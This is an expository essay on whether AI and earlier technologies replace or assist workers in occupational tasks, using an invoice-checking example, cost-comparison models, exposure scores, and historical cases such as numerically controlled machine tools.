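# Replacing or assisting workers: what determines how a technology is used in occupational tasks

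## What replacing and assisting a worker mean at the level of a task

A technology can do a task in a worker's place or help the worker do it. Economists call the first outcome substitution (or automation) and the second augmentation. People have argued over this distinction for textile machinery, machine tools and industrial robots, and now argue over it for artificial intelligence (AI), which can read documents, write text and make routine judgements that office staff used to make. Pay, skill requirements and the number of jobs may all depend on which outcome occurs. Researchers disagree about what determines the outcome. Some point to what the machine can do and what it costs, and others to the people who build, buy, work with or regulate it.

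### Tasks, jobs and O*NET

A task is a unit of work with a definite result, such as checking an invoice. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does. The International Labour Organization's definition, as reproduced by Cedefop (the European Union's agency for vocational training), includes self-employment as well as work for an employer. An occupation is a class of similar jobs. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), a study of postings on an online labour marketplace, describes bundling as a trade-off, because dividing work more finely brings gains but requires somebody to put the pieces back together.

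Much of the research on tasks relies on the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors through a grant to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. According to its online *Overview*, O*NET has full data for 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, which are grouped into about 2,000 detailed activities and, at the broadest level, 41 general ones. The Department of Labor says the data come from continuing surveys of workers in each occupation, supplemented in some cases by occupation experts.

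O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, which covers people who check invoices, lists 28 tasks, each with an importance score. Checking figures, postings and documents for accuracy scores 92, and matching order forms with invoices scores 78. The other tasks range from payroll and bank deposits to answering the telephone. A newer copy of the record gives employment in 2024 as 1,613,400. Asked how automated the job was, 21% of survey respondents chose "highly automated" and 35% chose "not at all automated". This spread is only weak evidence that workplaces organise the same work differently, because the category includes both accounts payable specialists and general accounting assistants, and some respondents may hold different jobs.

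A list of tasks leaves out the links between them. Crowston and Bolici, in *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, describe a computer support specialist who answers users' questions and also monitors the system. A change in the questions can signal a change in the system, so if a program answers them, the specialist loses a source of information. An invoice clerk may likewise be the first to notice that a supplier's prices are gradually rising. Willems, Hotan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI*, go further and object to any analysis that treats tasks as separate units that AI can replace or augment without affecting the others. Their criticism counts against forecasts that add up task scores and call the total a job loss. It counts much less against using tasks to describe who did what, which is all the next example does.

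### One tool, three arrangements

Take a clerk in the accounts office of a manufacturer. A supplier's bill arrives for 200 steel brackets. Before the company pays, someone has to compare the bill with the purchase order and with the warehouse's record of what arrived, and then pay, query or reject it. The company buys an AI tool that reads all three documents and produces a verdict. Suppose the verdict is right for 97 invoices in 100. The company can use the tool in at least three ways:

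- (a) The tool processes invoices alone. Its verdict goes straight to the payment system, the clerk never sees the bill, and three invoices in 100 go wrong.
- (b) The tool drafts a decision. The verdict appears on the clerk's screen, and the clerk approves or changes it. A wrong verdict does harm only if the clerk misses it.
- (c) The tool flags errors afterwards. The clerk checks the bill unaided and records a decision, and the tool raises a flag if its own verdict differs. A wrong verdict now costs a needless second look, or lets one of the clerk's own slips through.

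All three arrangements use the same software, which reads the same documents, reaches the same verdicts and makes the same mistakes. They differ in when the verdict arrives, who sees it, and whether it triggers a payment, a draft or a flag. Crowston and Bolici split an information task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In arrangement (a), the software performs all four stages. In (b), it performs the first two and proposes an action. In (c), the clerk performs all four, and the software repeats most of them as a check.

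A tool's capability still limits how a company can use it. No sensible company would let a tool pay bills on its own if it were right only 60 times in 100. But a tool good enough for (a) is also good enough for (b) and (c), so an observer cannot predict from its capability alone which one the company will adopt.

Companies already run versions of this. The consultancy Deloitte reports that at a client using its Zora AI agent, 92% of invoices go from input to approval or rejection without human interaction, with a target of nearly 99%. That is close to (a), though the figure comes from the seller. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, an agent from Coupa, a maker of purchasing software, prepares a batch of payments, but a human "or a separate system" must approve the release. This looks like (b), but no clerk is involved if the approver is a second system.

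### Two ends of a range

Substitution means the technology does a task a worker used to do. Augmentation means the worker still does the task, or is responsible for its result, and the technology helps. Many real arrangements fall between the two.

At Deloitte's client, the other 8% of invoices still need a person. Crowston and Bolici call this pattern blended decision making, in which the system decides the cases it can handle and defers the rest. The tool has replaced the clerk for most individual invoices, but only partly for the whole task, which a database would list as "checking invoices".

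Arrangement (b) covers a wide part of the range because the review, a person's check of a machine's output before anyone uses it, can be more or less thorough. A clerk with 40 drafts a day can open the purchase order behind each one, but a clerk with 400 has little more than a minute for each and will mostly click "approve". Crowston and Bolici note that a worker may formally have the final say but face such obstacles to using it that the task is completely automated in practice. Their example is a doctor who fears a malpractice suit for departing from an expert system's advice.

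The label also depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. A step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if AI does it and a person verifies the output, and automated if the output passes to the next AI step without anyone checking it. When a clerk approves drafts, the tool reads the bill, finds the purchase order, compares quantities and drafts a verdict, and the clerk verifies only the verdict. Three of these steps are automated and one is augmented. The analyst will therefore report mostly replacement when counting steps, but assistance when counting the whole task.

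Datasets also define automation and augmentation differently, so their percentages do not all measure the same thing. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the AI model Claude, sorts conversations with Claude into five types and groups those into automation and augmentation. Its June 2026 report counts a conversation as automated when the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. If a clerk pastes in a bill, asks for a verdict and then spends four minutes checking the answer against the files, the conversation would count as automated because the checking happens outside the chat. Under Demirer and colleagues' definition, the same episode would be augmentation. Other schemes use more than two categories. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) has a five-level Human Agency Scale, and *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) compares cases in which the same task is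 labelled differently in different countries.

Technologies that assist workers differ in the kind of help they give as well as the amount. Gilbert (2023), in *Reframing Automation*, distinguishes high-discretion augmentation, where for example an architect uses software to try out designs, from low-discretion augmentation, where for example a factory worker must follow a single method and take photographs to prove it. A clerk who approves drafts could end up in either position.

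All this lends some support to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), which calls the automation–augmentation distinction "conceptually vague". The distinction is clear enough at the ends of the range but vague in the middle, where the two labels are less useful than asking who decides first, who can overrule whom and has the time to do so, and who is accountable for a wrong payment.

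### Task, job, firm and economy

Much confusion arises because people use "replace" and "assist" for both tasks and jobs. So far they have described a task. Applied to a job, they describe what happens to the clerk's whole bundle of tasks. If the tool takes over invoice checking, the clerk still has the other tasks, and the employer may add new ones, leave the job narrower or merge it with another. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model two cases, in which AI either assists with one task inside a job or supplies that task alone while a person supplies the rest. They object to inferring job losses directly from task lists because "labor markets price jobs, not tasks".

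At the level of the firm, the question is how many people it employs and for which tasks. Suppose five clerks each check 1,000 invoices a month, at five minutes an invoice. Checking takes them about 417 hours a month in total, roughly half of their 850 working hours, and other tasks fill the rest. Suppose also that approving a draft takes one minute, and that the number of invoices and the other work stay the same.

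| Arrangement | Hours spent checking per month | Clerks the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 417 | 5 |
| (c) Tool flags errors afterwards | 417, plus time on flags | 5 or slightly more |
| (b) Tool drafts, clerk approves | 83 | about 3 |
| (a) Tool processes alone | 0 | about 2.5 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on their exact values. At the level of the task, (b) and (c) both count as assistance, unlike (a), but in its effect on the team, (b) is closer to (a) than to (c). Each clerk who stays has a helpful tool, but the team may still need two fewer people. Whether it shrinks depends partly on how much more work arrives once checking gets cheaper.

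Deloitte's client looks like a case of this. Its clerks and accountants get help, in that they now spend less time chasing missing codes and mismatched orders, but Deloitte also reports that the company cut its full-time-equivalent staff for invoice processing by 50%. Deloitte says resources shifted to "more meaningful tasks", so some of those staff may have been reassigned rather than dismissed. A technology can also help one kind of worker and displace another. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows in a model that a tightly bundled senior job can survive while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* makes a similar point about an earlier machine, arguing that calling its operator "augmented" overlooks the several workers the machine displaced.

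Surveys of firms seldom show whether a technology has replaced or assisted a worker in a task. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The survey has separate questions about workers' tasks, which are needed because a firm whose tool pays bills on its own and a firm whose tool only flags mistakes both count as users of AI.

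For the economy as a whole, "replacing" and "assisting" refer to the demand for groups of workers. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) assume that workers and machines are perfect substitutes within a given task, and show that they can still be imperfect substitutes overall, because each specialises in what it does comparatively well. A tool that fully replaces a clerk at checking invoices may therefore be a poor replacement for clerks in general. Conversely, a better drill makes a worker more productive at drilling, but the wages of people who drill can fall if customers want little more drilling at the lower price. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore warn against using "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for everything that works alongside labour. They separately categorise technologies that create new tasks for people, which in their model always raise wages. In US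 data on 500 groups of workers from 1980 to 2016, the relative wage of a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation fell by 12%, while 10% more new tasks went with a relative rise of 8.5%.

### Whose decisions could matter

The choice among the three arrangements could fall to the developer, the employer, the worker or the lawmaker. The developer decides whether the invoice tool comes with an approval screen and whether that screen is on by default. The employer chooses the arrangement, groups the remaining tasks into jobs and sets the number of drafts a clerk must process. Within those limits, the worker decides whether to read the drafts or approve them unread. The lawmaker can require a human signature on payments, tax software and wages differently, or give employees a right to consultation before the employer introduces the tool. Gilbert treats automation as a series of choices in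 design, development and deployment, and considers deployment inside firms the most significant. Other researchers would emphasize different choices, or would say that capability and cost leave all four parties little to choose.

The question, then, is this: holding the technology fixed, how much of the outcome do these parties' decisions explain?

Suppose 100 companies buy the same invoice tool at the same price. If 95 of them let it process invoices without a clerk's approval, employers' and workers' decisions probably explain little about how it is used. If half do this and half have a clerk approve its drafts, something other than the tool explains the difference. It may not be free choice, because companies differ in how messy their invoices are, what they pay clerks and what a wrong payment costs them, and a fair comparison has to account for those differences first. If a law required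 a clerk's signature, all 100 would have a clerk approve drafts, and a comparison between companies would show no variation even though lawmakers had decided how the tool was used. Evidence on the influence of developers and lawmakers therefore has to come from comparisons across products and across legal systems.

Developers also complicate the comparison, because they make the technology it is supposed to hold fixed. One solution is to separate the underlying model from the product built on it, and Anthropic's June report allows a rough version of this. In ordinary chat and in Cowork, its product for longer office tasks, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange. In Claude Code, where Claude can carry out long jobs on its own, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Some of that gap could reflect Claude Code's heavier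 use of the most capable models, but among sessions that ran on the same class of model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale of AI autonomy. People who want to hand work over may pick the product that makes it easy, so the remaining gap reflects both the developer's design and the user's preference, rather than a difference in the model's capability.

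## The view that capability and cost decide

Perhaps most of the decisions that developers, employers, workers and lawmakers may face about a technology have only one sensible answer. An employer who pays $2.50 for work that a machine can do equally well for 50 cents will sooner or later use the machine, while one whose machine cannot do the work will keep the worker. If capability and cost decide, the 100 companies that buy the same invoice tool should mostly use it alike. Any differences should come from wages, the volume of invoices or the cost of a mistake, and seldom from managers' preferences.

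### Tasks with explicit rules

The most influential version of this view predates modern AI. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) argues that computers in a workplace carry out stored instructions. Its earliest example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. By 2003 computers had become far faster and cheaper than the loom, but somebody still had to specify every step in advance.

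Autor and colleagues therefore define a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Driving through city traffic is routine in the everyday sense for most adults, but they classed it as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules a driver follows. They explain this with a line from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell". They also separate manual tasks from tasks that involve information or other people, which gives four groups, and they make a prediction for each.

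| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Information and interaction | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect either way. |

Computers help with nonroutine work, on this account, because routine work is one of its ingredients. A lawyer who can search every relevant case in minutes writes a better brief, so an hour of the lawyer's time becomes more valuable. Autor and colleagues express the idea as a production function:

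output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much nonroutine work matters in production. Routine labour and computers are added together, so a firm can swap one for the other at a fixed rate. Firms buy the cheapest combination, so a routine worker cannot earn more for a given amount of work than a computer costs for the same amount. When the price of computing halves, routine pay also halves, and routine workers who are nearly as good at nonroutine work move into it. Every change in the model comes from the falling price of computers.

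To test this, Autor and colleagues combined task ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O*NET, with data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. They scored jobs for each kind of task on a 100-point scale based on the 1960 workforce. Between 1970 and 1998, the average score fell by 8.7 points for routine information tasks and rose by 11.5 points for nonroutine interactive tasks, such as directing and planning others' work. The shift was small in the 1960s, when few firms had computers, and was later concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. It also appeared within single occupations and among workers with similar education.

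This is good evidence that computers pushed work in the same direction at many employers, but weaker evidence that they left employers no choice. In one test, Autor and colleagues used the share of routine tasks in 140 industries in 1960 to predict which industries would adopt computers by 1997. An industry with a routine share 10 percentage points higher was, on average, 19 points higher in the ranking of computer use. But routine share accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between industries. Some of the rest is surely measurement error, since the proxy for routine manual work was a rating of finger dexterity. Industry averages also hide any differences in how rival employers used the same machines.

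The line between what computers can and cannot do has moved since 2003. Autor and colleagues gave the handwriting on a personal cheque as an example of something a computer could not read by following rules, and they mentioned neural networks only in a footnote, as a technology that had so far played little part. Machines that learn from examples do not need written rules, and they now read handwriting and draft legal documents, both of which were classed as nonroutine. A defender of the theory can reply that firms still hand over the tasks that machines do cheaply, and that machines now do more tasks cheaply, so the principle survives even though the routine and nonroutine categories do not. Making that reply precise requires a rule that does not depend on whether a task is routine.

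### The cost of a unit of output

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo supplied one. As Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, explains in a review of their model, making any product requires many tasks, and for each task a firm compares the cost of getting it done by a person with the cost of getting it done by a machine. In simpler notation than Restrepo's, the machine does the task if

r / m < w / h

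where r is what the machine costs per hour, m is how many units of the task it completes in an hour, w is the worker's hourly wage and h is how many units the worker completes in an hour.

Suppose the invoice clerk earns $30 an hour and checks 12 invoices in that time. Each check costs $2.50, so a tool that costs 50 cents an invoice takes over the task. In a country where clerks earn $5 an hour, the same check costs about 42 cents, so the clerk keeps the task even though the tool is equally capable there. Capability enters the rule through m. If the tool cannot check invoices at all, m is zero and no price is low enough for it to replace the clerk. Improving the tool has the same effect as lowering its price, because both reduce r / m.

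Like Acemoglu and colleagues, Restrepo assumes that a worker and a machine are perfect substitutes within a task. Under this assumption, a machine never assists a worker with a task, because whichever is cheaper does all of it. Machines assist workers only across tasks, when cheap machine work in one makes human work in another more valuable. Restrepo acknowledges in a footnote that some machines need a person to tend them and that some customers prefer to deal with people, but leaves both complications out of the main model.

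The rule says who does a task. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, work out what then happens to labour demand, the amount of work employers want to hire at a given wage. They distinguish three effects:

- The displacement effect is the loss of the task itself. Employers need fewer hours of human work for the same output.
- The productivity effect comes from the money saved. Lower costs allow more output, which raises demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken over.
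- The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage. Computers removed some office work but created jobs in programming, database design and computer security.

The first two effects can differ greatly in size. The 50-cent invoice tool and one that costs $2.40 would both undercut the clerk's $2.50 and displace the clerk from the task, but the first saves 80% of the cost and the second saves 4%. The second tool reduces demand for clerks as much as the first, but produces almost no savings to create demand elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" and suggest automated customer service as an example. In their model, these technologies are more likely to hurt workers as a group than technologies that save much more.

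Over longer periods, new tasks can offset the loss of work to machines. As horse-powered reapers spread through American agriculture between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm output fell from 33% to 17%. Demand for labour in the whole economy still grew, because production moved into industry, which needed more labour and was creating new kinds of work. Labour's share of industrial output rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

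Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year while new tasks raised it by 0.47%, nearly offsetting the loss. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement sped up to 0.70% a year and new tasks slowed to 0.35%. They inferred these effects from industry data without observing tasks directly. Where labour's share of an industry's output fell by more than wages and the price of capital could explain, they attributed the remainder to automation. Anything else that shrank labour's share, such as weaker bargaining power, could therefore be counted as displacement.

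Acemoglu and colleagues later used more direct measures of automation and new tasks for their 500 groups of American workers. Together, automation and new tasks account for 67% to 84% of the changes in relative wages between the groups from 1980 to 2016. Few explanations in labour economics do as well, so the division of tasks between people and machines is hard to dismiss as a side issue. But the result covers broad groups over 36 years, and it cannot show whether two employers with the same machine divided the work in the same way. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that they would, because in their theory firms use machines for every task the technology can do, since that is cheaper.

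Better support for the rule comes from places where labour is scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo point to Germany, Japan and South Korea, where workforces are ageing rapidly and firms adopted automation as middle-aged production workers became harder to find. They also apply the idea to the nineteenth century, when labour was scarcer in the United States than in Britain. These cases fit the rule's prediction that firms will use machines for more tasks where workers cost more. However, the cases compare countries, where wages differ a great deal, while neighbouring firms pay clerks roughly the same.

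### How researchers score exposure

To forecast with the cost rule, researchers need to know which tasks a technology can do. They usually use exposure scores, which are estimates, based on task descriptions, of how much a technology could affect an occupation. Typically, raters go through a list of tasks, such as O*NET's, and judge whether the technology could do each one or speed it up. Researchers then combine the ratings into one score for the occupation, sometimes giving more weight to more important tasks, and compare it with employment or pay.

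O*NET lists 28 tasks for bookkeeping clerks. If raters decide that AI could do 14 of them, the unweighted score is 0.5. A score weighted by importance will be higher if those 14 include the most important tasks, such as checking figures.

The scores differ mainly in who or what does the rating. *Position* (Lee, 2026) gives a short history. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published an early and much-cited set of scores for computerisation in general. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) used crowdsourced ratings of how suitable tasks were for machine learning. Michael Webb (2020) used the text of patents, reasoning that inventions show what a technology is for. After large language models appeared, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023) used the judgement of human experts and of a model to match the capabilities of large language models to occupations.

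These scores measure capability, which is only part of the cost rule. A clerk's work would get the same score at $30 an hour as at $5, and the same score whether the tool processes invoices alone, drafts decisions for approval or flags errors afterwards. Lee separates what AI can do from "realized use", which also depends on factors such as the firm's data, its managers' beliefs and whether workers accept the tool. Researchers can use task surveys and chat records to examine how closely the two match.

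Scores also go out of date. Early language models handled only text, so the first scores were highest for jobs with a lot of reading and writing. Models that work with images, audio and code can do a wider range of tasks, so a rater looking at the same 28 tasks today would probably tick more of them than in 2023.

### Errors and review

The cost rule compares a unit of machine work with a unit of human work as if the two were equally good. They rarely are. An AI tool may be much cheaper than a clerk and make three times as many mistakes, and a clerk who reviews the tool's output may catch most of them. The rule can take this into account with one more term:

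total cost = cost of doing the task + (error rate × cost of an error)

This example uses invented numbers. A task takes a worker one hour at $30 an hour, and the worker gets 2% of cases wrong. An AI tool does it for $1 and gets 6% wrong. If a worker spends 15 minutes reviewing each of the tool's results, the cost rises to $8.50 and the error rate falls to 1.5%. The last three columns give the total cost per task for errors of different seriousness.

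| Arrangement | Cost before errors | Error rate | Error costs $100 | Error costs $400 | Error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | $30.00 | 2% | $32.00 | $38.00 | $50.00 |
| AI alone | $1.00 | 6% | $7.00 | $25.00 | $61.00 |
| AI with review | $8.50 | 1.5% | $10.00 | $14.50 | $23.50 |

Having the worker do the task alone is never the cheapest option, because AI with review costs less and makes fewer errors. The company therefore only has to decide whether to pay for the review. Reviewing 100 results costs $750 and prevents 4.5 errors, or about $167 for each error prevented. The company should pay for the review if an error would cost it more than that, and otherwise let the AI work alone. Two companies can therefore rationally use the same tool in different ways. For example, a company that occasionally pays $20 too much for stationery has no reason to review, while one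 that might send a large sum to a fraudster does.

Improvements in the technology can raise or lower the threshold. If the tool's own error rate falls from 6% to 3% and the reviewed rate stays at 1.5%, the same $750 prevents only 1.5 errors, so the threshold rises to $500 and replacement becomes the cheaper choice for many more tasks. If reviewers instead keep catching three in four errors, the reviewed rate falls too, and the threshold rises only to about $333. If the tool's error rate stays at 6% but review takes half as long and catches as many errors, review costs $3.75 a task and the threshold drops to about $83, making assistance the cheaper choice for more tasks. If halving the time also halved the number of errors caught, the threshold would stay at $167.

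So cost decides in this example, but the company sets some of the costs. It has little influence over the hourly wage or the price of the tool, but a lot over the 15 minutes of review. A reviewer who sees the purchase order next to the AI's verdict will work faster than one who has to search for it, and a reviewer who knows the suppliers will spot an odd price sooner. The cost of an error also depends on procedure, since a company that holds every payment for a day has time to stop a wrong one.

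A company can partly control even the tool's error rate. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's remark that control over the environment can replace flexibility in the machine. A robot that cannot cope with a cluttered workshop may do well on a tidy assembly line, and an invoice tool will make fewer mistakes if the company persuades all its suppliers to use one electronic form. Cash machines, another of their examples, took over much of a bank teller's work even though they could not verify signatures, because customers could identify themselves with a card and a code instead.

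Two companies that both minimise cost can choose opposite arrangements, even with the same tool, the same wage and the same loss of $120 from each error. If a review takes 15 minutes at the first company, AI alone is cheaper, at $8.20 a task against $10.30 with review. If the second company has already trained its reviewers and given them a better screen, so that a review takes seven and a half minutes, AI with review costs $6.55 and is cheaper than AI alone. A believer in the cost view would expect the first company to copy the second in time, at least if the saving of $1.65 a task covers the training and the screen. Whether that happens depends on how strong competition is.

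### Hierarchy, scale and risk

A more elaborate version of the same idea is the Human–AI Task Allocation model, which Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, set out for organisations with several layers of management. Its central condition is that moving a task from a person to an AI system reduces the organisation's cost if and only if

AI's direct cost + λ × AI's risk < person's direct cost + λ × person's risk

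The number λ measures how much the organisation cares about risk, so an AI system that costs less than a person can still lose the comparison if it is riskier. The risk of using a person includes mistakes, absence and resignation. For AI, Banerjee and colleagues add up three weighted risks: that the system is unreliable, that it breaks a regulation, and that it damages the organisation's reputation. The weights differ between industries, so a hospital might give the most weight to regulation and a retailer to reputation.

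Scale matters in the model because every place that uses the system shares the cost of developing it. Suppose development costs $1 million a year. With 10 deployments, each bears $100,000, which is more than most clerks earn. With 10,000 deployments, each bears $100, and the system becomes cheap enough to compete for the clerk's task without being any more capable. The cost of training people can't be shared in this way, because each new clerk has to learn the job.

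Hierarchy matters because managers cost more than the people they manage, and in the model the gap widens as an organisation adds layers. With three layers of management and a plausible-looking parameter value, managers cost 1.15, 1.32 and 1.52 times as much as a line worker, from the lowest layer to the top. On cost alone, the best person to replace would be the chief executive. But the risks of handing over a task also tend to be greatest at the top, where decisions have the largest consequences. If savings shrink and feasibility grows in the right proportions further down the hierarchy, middle managers are the most exposed to replacement. Banerjee and colleagues present this as a possibility and offer no evidence that real organisations meet the condition.

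In the model, each task goes entirely to whichever candidate is cheapest. A small change in cost usually has no effect, but if it makes a different candidate cheapest, the whole task switches. People and AI share a single task only if their costs are exactly equal or an outside constraint requires it. For example, if a law requires people to do at least 20% of a task for which AI is cheaper, the model predicts that they will do exactly 20%. An organisation can still use both people and AI, because people may be cheaper for some tasks and AI for others.

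This result follows from adding costs linearly. Banerjee and colleagues do not fully model how a person checks an AI system's output, which mattered most in the error example. If the only options were the worker alone and the AI alone, the example would have a single threshold, at $725 per error. Below it the AI would do the task unchecked, and above it the worker would do the task unaided. Yet AI with review is cheaper than both whenever an error costs more than $167. An analyst could add reviewed AI to the model as a third option, but would have to work out its cost and error rate separately.

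The model also assumes that the finished task is worth the same whoever does it. In the model, pay rises with skill, so above some skill level AI is cheaper than the worker. But Banerjee and colleagues hold the worker's risk constant in that comparison, which leaves out the benefit of skilled workers making fewer mistakes. They note that the result does not show skilled workers to be more vulnerable in general.

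The breadth of the model's costs is a harder problem for anyone who wants to use it as evidence. Banerjee and colleagues include supervision, coordination and communication as well as wages and software, and allow λ to differ between organisations. They say that two organisations with similar direct costs may make different choices because they weigh the risks differently. If a company turns down an AI tool that looks cheap, one can always attribute the decision to a hidden cost or a high λ, so no choice would count against the rule. To test it, a researcher would have to measure wages, review times and losses from errors before looking at which arrangement the company chose.

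## The view that employers decide when they design jobs

People who think employers decide the outcome argue that a technology's effect on workers depends mainly on job design, meaning the employer's decisions about which tasks to group into which jobs, and with what authority, training and pay. They start from the point that a company can change which use of an invoice tool is cheapest by training its reviewers or giving them a better screen. Wages and software prices still matter on this view, but managers may want more from a machine than low costs.

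Simons (2019) gives a broad version of this view in *The Machines Are Not So Easy to Ride*, attributing job losses and gains to "a complex interplay between technology and business objectives". For example, toll booths that read number plates by video can cost more than staffed ones, so saving wages cannot be the only reason to install them. Simons points to crime-fighting, fraud prevention and smoother traffic. The essay also treats software that writes software as a sixty-year-old dream that nobody had turned into a working product, which is out of date now that AI writes a great deal of software.

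"Business objectives" is also vague enough to fit almost any decision. Researchers have suggested more specific reasons why employers might use the same machine differently: doing one task may help with another, managers may want control over skilled workers, a machine may change how hard the people who work alongside it work, and employees may bargain over its use.

### Tasks that help with one another

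*Multi-Task Learning and the Reorganization of Work* (Lindbeck and Snower, 1999) models an employer who can have each worker specialise in one task or divide their time between two. Specialising raises productivity because people get better at a task the more time they spend on it. Combining tasks raises productivity if what a worker learns from one task helps with the other, which Lindbeck and Snower call an informational task complementarity. A salesperson, for example, learns what customers want and can use that knowledge when repairing or redesigning the product.

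A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Two clerks cover two tasks, checking invoices and dealing with suppliers. A clerk with no special experience checks 10 invoices an hour. Practice adds 4 an hour for a clerk who only checks invoices, and 2 for a clerk who checks them half the day. Spending the other half with suppliers adds 3 more, because the clerk learns which suppliers tend to overcharge. A specialist therefore checks 14 invoices an hour and a clerk with both tasks checks 15, so the employer should combine the tasks. If dealing with suppliers added only 1, the clerk with both tasks would check 13, and the employer should keep the tasks separate.

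Let s be the gain from full-time practice at a task and c the gain that full-time experience of the other task would bring. An even split yields half of each, so combining the tasks is better whenever c is greater than s. In the full model, workers may also be naturally better at one of the tasks. They may like variety and accept lower pay for a mixed job, or dislike it and need higher pay. The employer chooses the most profitable division of time. The result is either a specialised job, which Lindbeck and Snower call "Tayloristic" after the management pioneer Frederick Taylor, or a mixed one, which they call "holistic".

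Technology matters in the model because it changes s and c. Lindbeck and Snower argue that assembly lines and single-purpose machines raised the gains from specialising in the early twentieth century, while programmable machines and computer networks later raised the gains from combining tasks. Earlier theories of the division of labour predicted the opposite effect for networks, because cheaper communication helps specialists coordinate, so firms should divide work more finely. Both effects are plausible. Lindbeck and Snower show that their mechanism could work, and they cite surveys from several countries in which teamwork and job rotation had spread, but they do not estimate how much of the change came from technology rather than from better-educated workers or changing tastes.

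In the model, taking a task away from a worker also takes away what the worker would learn from doing it. Under the simple cost rule, a tool that checks an invoice for 50 cents replaces a clerk who does it for $2.50. But if each check also teaches the clerk something worth $2.20 in later dealings with suppliers, the company loses 20 cents per invoice by using the tool. If somebody else deals with suppliers and never talks to the clerk, that knowledge is worth nothing to the company, and the tool saves the full $2. A bank that introduced digital images of cheques had to make a similar decision about which tasks to keep together in one job.

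A defender of the cost view can count the lost knowledge as part of the tool's cost, and the rule then gives the right answer at both companies. Lindbeck and Snower would hardly object, since employers in their model maximise profit, and two with the same staff, customers and equipment would design the same jobs. But the tool's price and the clerk's wage are then no longer enough to predict the outcome. It also depends on what else is in the clerk's job, which the employer decided earlier, perhaps long before anybody offered the company an AI tool.

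### Machine tools and managerial control

Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, proposed a less benign motive in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Skilled workers know things about production that their managers do not, which gives them some power over how the work is done and how fast. Braverman argued that managers respond by studying the work, moving the planning into an office and leaving workers to carry out instructions. A machine that follows a plan drawn up elsewhere makes this easier. Sociologists call the result deskilling.

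The cost rule explains much of this without a theory of control. The nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage observed that dividing up a craft makes it cheaper, and Braverman adopted the point. If a machinist earns $40 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $320. If only two of those hours need the machinist's full skill, an employer who gives the other six to an operator on $20 an hour pays $200 instead. Braverman's argument goes beyond the cost rule only if managers value control separately from cheaper labour. Science for the People's *Unionized or Computerized* quotes the technology analyst Harley Shaiken, who said the issue was "skill as a roadblock to managerial control over production".

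The historian David Noble looked for such a motive in the automation of machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts. As Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, describes, engineers in the late 1940s had two ways to get instructions onto a tape that could run a machine:

- In record-playback, which General Electric (GE), the machine-tool maker Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing the tape back produced copies.
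- In numerical control, a programmer worked from the engineering drawing, turned the shape into a mathematical path for the cutting tool and wrote the path as coded instructions. The inventor John Parsons sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine three years later.

Record-playback multiplied the machinist's skill, while numerical control was meant to do without it. According to Noble, both could work to within a thousandth of an inch. Yet the aircraft industry and the makers of control systems dropped record-playback. It was well suited to small workshops because it needed no programmers or computers, but they never had the chance to buy it.

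Noble's best evidence about motive comes from the people involved. One person at a demonstration of record-playback complained, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." A consulting engineer who had worked on both technologies at GE explained that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds and output, whereas numerical control put management in charge. The timing and secrecy fit too. GE started its project soon after its 1946 strike, the biggest in its history, and kept the project secret. Parsons was careful not to tell the union at his factory about numerical control.

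One could reply that numerical control won because it was better, and Noble concedes much of this. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that a machine had to cut along four or five axes, and neither record-playback nor manual methods could make them. Numerical control also promised larger savings on the templates and fixtures that guide a cut or hold a part in place, and on the wages of the people who made them. Noble says he emphasises managerial control mainly because other accounts leave it out. That is a good reason to write about it, but it doesn't show that managerial control mattered more than five-axis machining.

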